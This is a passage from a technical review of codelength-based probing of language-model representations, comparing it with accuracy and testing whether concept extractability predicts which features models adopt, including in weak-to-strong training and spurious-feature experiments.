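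Sun and colleagues cite Blier and Ollivier's finding that variational codes are often loose and prequential codes much tighter. This was clearly true of Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers, but not of all the ELMo results. In those, the variational code was usually longer than the prequential code for the trained contextual layers, but shorter for the random layers on all seven tasks. Voita and Titov suspect that the variational code did poorly on the images because of the particular variational method used.

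### Few labels in the early blocks

The only reversal between accuracy and the online code in the seven-task experiment is in the last row of the table of disagreements. On coreference, random contextual layers give slightly higher accuracy than layer 0 but a longer online code. This is an exception to Voita and Titov's statement that random context is better than none under both codes.

The rankings may differ because the learning curves cross. A probe can learn quickly from layer 0, where each word always has the same vector. Random layers mix in neighbouring words, which makes the vectors more variable, so the probe learns more slowly but ends up slightly more accurate. Codelength includes this slow start, whereas final accuracy is measured only after training. This explanation fits Whitney and colleagues' finding that layer 0 had the shortest code on a small tagging dataset.

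With very small datasets, the early blocks can also make the online code unreliable. The relations task has 6,851 training examples and 19 classes. If the first block contains 0.1 per cent of the data, the first probe is trained on about seven examples, too few to include every class. At layer 0, the online code for this task was 15.9 kbits and the variational code was 11.5 kbits, a much larger difference than on any other task at that layer.

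Layer 2's lead on relations under the online code is correspondingly small, at 0.2 kbits, or 200 bits. A label takes 6.6 bits when the probe gives it a probability of only 1 per cent, so about 30 confident mistakes in the early blocks would cancel the lead. Repeating the calculation with the examples in several different orders would show whether the lead holds.

### BERT and its relatives

Fayyaz and colleagues ran the online code on five of the same tasks. ELECTRA scored highest on all five by both F1 and compression. BERT beat XLNet by both measures on dependencies, named entities and semantic roles, but on the other two tasks, which of them did better depended on the measure.

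| Task | BERT: F1 | XLNet: F1 | BERT: compression | XLNet: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 91.17 | 91.34 | 4.58 | 3.97 |
| Relations | 80.63 | 82.07 | 3.04 | 2.97 |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the three models, it is 1 on three tasks and 0.33 on these two, an average of 0.73.

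The two reversals may have little to do with codelength. Each F1 score comes from a probe that reads a weighted mixture of all the model's layers, while each compression comes from the best single layer. If XLNet's information about coreference is spread over several layers, the mixture would help XLNet more than BERT. The F1 for relations also leaves out the class "Other", which the codelength includes. A fair test would compute both scores from the same probe on the same layer.

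Fayyaz and colleagues used codelength mainly to find where in each model a concept is easiest to extract. Earlier studies had often used a probe's mixture weights for this, assuming that a layer with a large weight was rich in information. But XLNet's input embeddings have much smaller norms than the vectors in its other layers, so a probe may give them a large weight to compensate. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that this undermines an earlier conclusion that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference.

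Scoring each layer separately avoids the problem. For dependencies, compression peaked at 14.1 in XLNet's sixth layer and fell to 7.3 in its last, while BERT's peaked at 15.3 in the eighth and fell to 11.1 in the last. Measuring accuracy one layer at a time would avoid the problem too. When Fayyaz and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on each layer to judge whether one sentence follows from another, performance was best in XLNet's early layers, BERT's middle ones and ELECTRA's deep ones. This is close to the pattern in the codelengths, though the task was different.

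In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used F1 and the online code to test whether language models represent the gender and age of a text's author. They compared several versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, and found consistent trends across the two measures, which they took as evidence that their approach was valid. They report the codelengths only in graphs, so the share of comparisons in which the two measures give opposite rankings is unknown.

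The agreement is also hard to judge for individual layers. Lauscher and colleagues trained each probe five times, and for gender and age the scores varied widely between runs compared with the differences between layers. This variation was smaller relative to the layer differences on their control task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. If two layers' scores overlap across runs, a reversal in their ranking would be weak evidence about either measure.

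### Comparing tasks

Codelength is less suited to deciding which of several concepts is easiest to extract. The table ranks the seven tasks by accuracy for ELMo's layer 1 and includes two ways of adjusting the online code for dataset size.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy | Bits per label | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 97.8 | 0.09 | 58.8 |
| Named entities | 18 | 95.0 | 0.21 | 19.8 |
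| Dependencies | 49 | 94.0 | 0.36 | 15.1 |
| Coreference | 2 | 92.9 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 91.9 | 0.35 | 16.7 |
| Constituents | 30 | 86.4 | 0.31 | 15.6 |
| Relations | 19 | 75.2 | 1.28 | 3.2 |

Accuracy, bits per label and compression rank the tasks differently. Any two of these measures put four of the 21 pairs of tasks in opposite orders, which gives a rank correlation of 0.62. Coreference is the third easiest task by bits per label but the second hardest by compression. It has only two classes, so uniform guessing takes 1 bit per label, and compression can be high only if the codelength is far below that.

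Compression doesn't fully correct for dataset size either. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* uses it to compare languages with different amounts of data. But the bits spent on learning are a smaller share of the total when there are more labels. Representation A in the earlier example had a compression of 3.03 after 1,000 labels. With 9,000 more labels at 0.20 bits each, its compression would be 4.69, though the concept would be no easier to extract. Using the same number of labels for each language would remove this effect.

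Readers also have to check which codelength is the numerator of the ratio. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower values mean easier extraction.

Unbalanced classes also distort comparisons between tasks. In the data that Lauscher and colleagues used, men wrote 79 per cent of the Reddit posts but half of the product reviews. Even with a representation that held no information about gender, the Reddit labels could be coded in 0.74 bits each, a compression of 1.35, while the review labels would take 1 bit each, a compression of 1.

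Within a single task, class imbalance can prevent accuracy from reflecting a real difference between representations. Suppose a representation lets a probe divide the Reddit posts into two groups, with women writing 45 per cent of the posts in the first and 5 per cent in the second. If the first group contains 40 per cent of the posts, women wrote 21 per cent overall. The probe's best guess is still "man" for every post, so its accuracy stays at 79 per cent. But its loss falls from 0.74 to 0.57 bits per label because it can be more confident about the second group. After enough labels, this representation would have a shorter codelength than a useless one, even though their accuracies would be equal.

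## How well extractability predicts which concept a model takes up

Training labels often fit more than one concept. If all the positive film reviews in a training set are long, a model could learn to recognise praise or length. Salience is how readily the model takes up one of these concepts rather than the other. Codelength and V-information can predict salience only if models tend to use the concepts that are easiest to extract.

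### Salience in weak-to-strong training

Salience matters most when nobody can supply enough correct labels to rule out rival concepts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model supervising a stronger one as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student could learn the intended concept or learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.

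Their main score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy measured against correct labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model fine-tuned on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 0.5. Students almost always scored higher than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. When predicting which chatbot replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

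Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can do well when the intended concept is already salient to it, but they leave the definition of salience open. One sign they consider is how easily the concept can be elicited. On many tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. This resembles the low excess description length that Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation.

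Another possible measure is the accuracy of a linear probe on the student's final layer. Burns and colleagues trained such probes on correct labels. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, the probes reached 72 per cent before any fine-tuning and 78 per cent after the model had been fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82 per cent. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports better linear probe performance on its key concepts after weak-to-strong training.

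Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had therefore made the intended concept easier to extract with a linear probe. But the probe was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's answers, so the student's representations contained information about the correct answers that its output did not reflect.

Burns and colleagues also tried to raise salience in advance. For the chatbot task, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model with the same extra training. They did not measure whether the concept had become easier to extract, so the result supports the general idea of salience more than any particular measure of it. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, in which case the text itself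 could have helped the student.

It also matters how easily the student can learn the rival concept, which here is the supervisor's mistakes. On the chatbot task, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate at first, then less accurate before finishing one pass through the data, as they began to fit the mistakes. Larger students still agreed with fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did. In initial experiments with different kinds of error, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

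Burns and colleagues reduced imitation by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. They warn that imitation may become a bigger problem, because a model trained on large amounts of human text may represent human judgements, including mistaken ones, very saliently.

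### Predicting the gains from representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a formula for how much of the supervisor's error a student will copy. It applies to linear models trained on frozen representations with a squared-error loss. Let y be the vector of correct labels for the n examples that the student trains on. The mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's is then approximately

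‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The matrices P_w and P_s describe which patterns of labels a linear model can fit from the weak and the strong representations. Xue and colleagues compute them from the inner products between the examples' representations, keeping only the directions that there is enough data to estimate well. P_w y is the part of the labels that the supervisor can fit, so (I − P_w)y is the part it gets wrong. Multiplying this by P_s keeps only the errors that a linear model can fit from the strong representations, and the student copies these errors.

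In one example, the correct label has a variance of 1, and the supervisor's representation is a noisy version of it in which noise makes up 40 per cent of the variance. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from predictions that are systematically too close to zero and 0.24 from the noise. The strong representation contains the label but not that noise, so the student copies only the error from predicting too close to zero. Its test error is therefore 0.16, even though it has enough spare dimensions to fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly.

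The formula requires correct labels, which are usually missing when the supervisor is weak. Xue and colleagues therefore use ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector of labels. This norm depends only on the representations.

Xue and colleagues tested the new measure by keeping the student fixed and varying its supervisor. The supervisors were 150 small transformers for predicting properties of molecules, 22 text-embedding models for moral judgements, and 28 smaller language models for three other language tasks. In the last group the student was Qwen-7B, and they fine-tuned all of its parameters. They report strong rank correlations between the measure and the student's error in all three settings. Among the smaller language models, a supervisor's size predicted the student's error poorly, but the new measure still predicted it.

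Like V-information for linear predictors, the measure depends on what a linear model can express, but it uses neither V-information nor codelength. Because it leaves out the labels, it has the same value for every concept defined on the same inputs, so it doesn't measure the salience of a particular concept. It can therefore rank supervisors, but it can't predict which of two concepts a student will take up. Marty and colleagues used codelengths to predict which of several features an image network would adopt, but without a weak supervisor.

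### Target and spurious features

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested codelength as a predictor of which feature a language model adopts. They started from an earlier finding that BERT, after fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, tends to judge that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second reuses the same words. For instance, it accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". This shortcut gave the right answer for 90 per cent of the training pairs with such overlap. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so high probe accuracy had not been enough to predict what BERT would use.

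Lovering and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. The target feature, t, determines the correct label. The spurious feature, s, usually occurs with t in training but does not determine the label. At first, half the training examples have both features and half have neither, so either feature predicts every label. The researchers then add some spurious-only examples, which have s but not t. Their label is negative, so they give the model evidence against relying on s.

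They define the relative extractability of the target as

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

where each MDL is the prequential codelength of labels that mark whether the feature is present. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. They expected a model to need fewer spurious-only examples when the ratio was higher.

The first test used a small LSTM and sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The table gives codelengths in kbits for 200,000 training examples.

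| Target feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Contains a repeated number anywhere | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals last number | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

For the first target, the LSTM made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or 200 sequences, were spurious-only. For the last, it still relied on the number 2 even when a large share of the examples were spurious-only. This fits the hypothesis, but the test has no targets with ratios between 0.0024 and 1.26. The two longest codelengths also exceed the 200 kbits that uniform guessing would give, because the network overfitted on the small early blocks.

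In the main experiment, models had to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences in 20 datasets generated from templates. Seven datasets concerned agreement between subject and verb, four concerned words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and nine concerned sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, tense, singular nouns and particular words. In one dataset, for example, every grammatical sentence contained "no" or "not". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a spurious-only example because it contains "not", but in a position that does not allow "ever".

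Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained transformers and an LSTM that used GloVe vectors, which don't change with a word's context. They began with 2,000 examples per dataset and tried seven shares of spurious-only examples, from zero to 50 per cent. They measured the evidence a model needed as the smallest share at which its F-score passed 0.99.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the evidence needed and several measures of extractability. A negative correlation for the ratio means a model needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract. The last column uses the area under the validation-loss curve instead of codelength.

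| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | Ratio | Difference, MDL(s) − MDL(t) | Ratio, from validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.72 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.56 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.02 |

The codelength ratio predicted how much evidence each model needed, most closely for BERT. When the target was the easier feature to extract, models tended to learn it even without spurious-only examples. In a web summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues instead use each model's average F-score as the outcome, and the correlations are between 0.57 and 0.83 for the transformers but only 0.14 for the LSTM.

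The correlations are rough estimates because they come from only twenty datasets. BERT's correlation of −0.82 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of approximately −0.59 to −0.93, and T5's correlation of −0.67 has an interval of approximately −0.32 to −0.86. Many of the datasets also come from similar templates, so the true uncertainty is larger. The results are good evidence that relative extractability matters, but they don't show that it matters more for BERT than for T5.

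Lovering and colleagues measured each codelength in this experiment by fine-tuning the whole model on a dataset labelled with a single feature, rather than by training a probe on frozen representations. They therefore showed that how quickly a model learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when the two compete. Codelengths from a probe on frozen representations might not predict this as well.

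Their measure of the target's extractability is also close to the outcome it is meant to predict. Sentences with the target but not the spurious feature are hard to generate, so they computed MDL(t) by training the model to separate spurious-only examples from examples with both features. A model has to learn the same distinction before it can abandon the spurious feature. On the number sequences, where they could generate target-only examples, both ways of computing MDL(t) ranked the targets in the same order, although the longest codelength rose from 398 to 607 kbits.

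Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. Something else, such as how often pretraining text requires a distinction, could affect both extractability and adoption. They suggest testing for causation by first training the model on a related task to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model adopts it with less evidence. *Bits That Count* used this kind of intervention when it taught a model a relevant skill in advance, but its experiment had no rival feature.

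### Concepts that are extractable but unused

A model can come to rely less on a concept even as the concept becomes easier to extract. Researchers have used debiasing methods to try to remove several biases, including BERT's reliance on overlapping words. These methods train a weak model to capture the bias, then train the main model to learn less from examples the weak model can already answer. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) compared debiased versions of BERT with ordinary fine-tuned ones.

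Linear probes were trained on the frozen representations to detect whether all the words of one sentence appear in the other, and were scored with the online code. Each model was also tested on pairs from HANS, a collection designed so that relying on this overlap gives the wrong answer. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but drawn from more kinds of text, ordinary fine-tuning raised compression for the overlap feature from 1.9 to 3.2, while the debiased models had compressions between 3.6 and 4.9. The debiased models were also more accurate on HANS, scoring 53 to 75 per cent compared with 39 per cent for the ordinary model.

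The pattern also held within one method. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased its debiasing strength, the bias became easier to extract. The extractability of nine general sentence properties, such as length and tense, changed much less on average, so debiasing had not simply made everything easier to extract.

The evidence across all their datasets is less consistent. The correlation between robustness and compression was positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, in six of the seven combinations of bias and dataset they tested. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and by the usual test none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On SNLI, two debiased models relied less on overlap than the ordinary model even though their compression was lower. It is safe to conclude that a model can rely less on a bias without the bias being harder to extract.

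One possible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. The result is also compatible with Lovering and colleagues' findings. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before the training whose outcome they wanted to predict, while Mendelson and Belinkov measured it afterwards. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, debiasing also changes the training objective to discourage use of one of the features. And without a codelength for the feature that the debiased models used instead, we can't tell whether the bias became easier to extract relative to that feature.

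A more direct check, called amnesic probing, is to remove a concept from a model's representations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model does not use the concept, removing it should make little difference. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, combined this check with prequential codelength. They studied Chronos-Bolt, a small transformer that forecasts time series, using pure sine waves from 2 to 250 Hz.

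Linear probes classified each wave's frequency as above or below a threshold. In all four blocks of the model's decoder, the labels compressed to a small fraction of the length of a uniform code, while random labels did not compress at all. Pagani and colleagues then erased the linear information about whether a frequency was high or low and let the model continue each wave. For most combinations of layers, this raised the typical error in the generated frequency only from 137.7 Hz to between 138 and 141 Hz. Erasing the information from the output layer alone reduced the error to 134.3 Hz.

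This suggests that the model hardly uses the information, but the result is hard to interpret because the model already forecast poorly before the erasure. Its forecasts were accurate only up to about 25 Hz, and always generating a frequency of zero would have given an error of about 145 Hz. The erasure therefore could not have made the forecasts much worse. It also removed only a linearly encoded two-way distinction, so the model could still have used frequency information in other forms.

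The unmodified model gives clearer evidence that extractable information can go unused. A linear probe could classify frequencies almost perfectly from the decoder's internal states, yet the model's own forecasts were unreliable over most of the same range. Some of those errors may have built up because the model generated each wave in several steps, using its earlier output as input. Finding out whether language models show a similar gap between codelength and use would require a separate test, on a task that the model performs well before the erasure.

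### Which version makes the better proxy

A concept's salience is relative to other concepts, so a measure that includes the competing concept should predict salience better than one that does not. Lovering and colleagues' correlations support this, but the size of the advantage varies by model. The target's codelength alone is a weak predictor for every model. The spurious feature's codelength alone predicts nearly as well as the ratio of the two codelengths for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and adding the target's codelength makes a large difference only for T5.

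The spurious feature's codelength may have been the better predictor partly because the spurious features varied much more in difficulty than the targets. For BERT, the targets' codelengths ranged from 93 to 443 bits, and the spurious features' from 12 to 3,421. The target's own codelength might show a stronger effect in a set of targets with a wider range, so the spurious feature's codelength may not be the better predictor elsewhere.

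The ratio and the difference between the codelengths perform about equally well in the table, but the rule that Marty and colleagues tested gives a reason to prefer the difference. Under it, a network adopts the target once the bits wasted by the shortcut exceed the extra bits needed to describe the target. Suppose the target takes 430 bits, the shortcut takes 30, and the model trains on 2,000 examples. If 1 per cent of the examples are spurious-only and the rest are split evenly between examples with both features and examples with neither, the shortcut wastes about 0.07 bits per label, or 142 bits in total. At 5 per cent it wastes 0.24 bits per label, or 476 bits. The target needs 400 more bits than the shortcut, so the model should switch to the target somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent.

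If the codelengths were 43 and 3 bits, the ratio would be the same, but 1 per cent would be more than enough evidence. The rule also explains why models can learn a target that is easier to extract than the shortcut without any spurious-only examples, since the shortcut then has no advantage in description length to offset. Using the rule to predict the thresholds for Lovering and colleagues' datasets would be a stronger test than a rank correlation.

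Choosing between frozen representations and full fine-tuning is harder, because none of these studies uses codelengths from both to predict the same outcome. Full fine-tuning has more direct support. It also matches how a model will take up a concept, and it can use information that a linear probe on one layer cannot. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on correct labels was 10 percentage points more accurate than a probe on the final layer.

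Frozen representations can still help predict the results of fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues computed their measure from models' activations before fine-tuning, and it predicted errors after full fine-tuning. It predicted them less well when they used only the last layer, so probing several frozen layers may give a better proxy for salience than probing one.

Full fine-tuning is also less useful as a proxy because comparing features requires fine-tuning the whole model repeatedly for each one. With a small dataset, it may take less compute to do the intended training and test the result on examples where the two features disagree. Frozen probes are more useful when the intended training would be compute-intensive or risky, or when there are many possible rival features to check.

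Codelength is clearly a better predictor than final accuracy. BERT and T5 both exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on all 20 datasets when they learned the target on its own, so final accuracy could not have predicted the large differences in how much evidence the models needed. The datasets differed in how quickly the models learned, which codelength takes into account.

The comparison with validation loss is closer. Averaged over the four transformers, the ratio's correlation with the evidence needed is −0.68 whether the ratio is computed from codelength or validation loss. Codelength did better for BERT, and validation loss did better for T5. The only large disagreement was for the LSTM, which learned only 11 of the 20 tasks. The validation-loss measure is the area under a whole curve, so it also reflects speed of learning. These results suggest that a researcher could use a learning curve of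 validation losses instead of a codelength, but they do not show that the final loss alone would be enough.

In weak-to-strong training, the student could learn the supervisor's pattern of mistakes instead of the correct concept. To measure how easily that pattern can be extracted, researchers could take examples with known answers and calculate how many bits it takes to encode which of the supervisor's labels are wrong, given the student's representations. If the supervisor is wrong on a random 20 per cent of examples, this takes 0.72 bits per label, and no probe can be expected to reduce it. If the mistakes are concentrated in a recognisable group, such as sentences with double negatives, the codelength could be much shorter, and the student would be more likely to learn the mistakes. Comparing this codelength with that of the correct labels would test whether relative extractability explains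 why students generalise better when errors are hard to imitate. Because the calculation needs some correct labels, researchers would have to try it first on tasks that people can still check.
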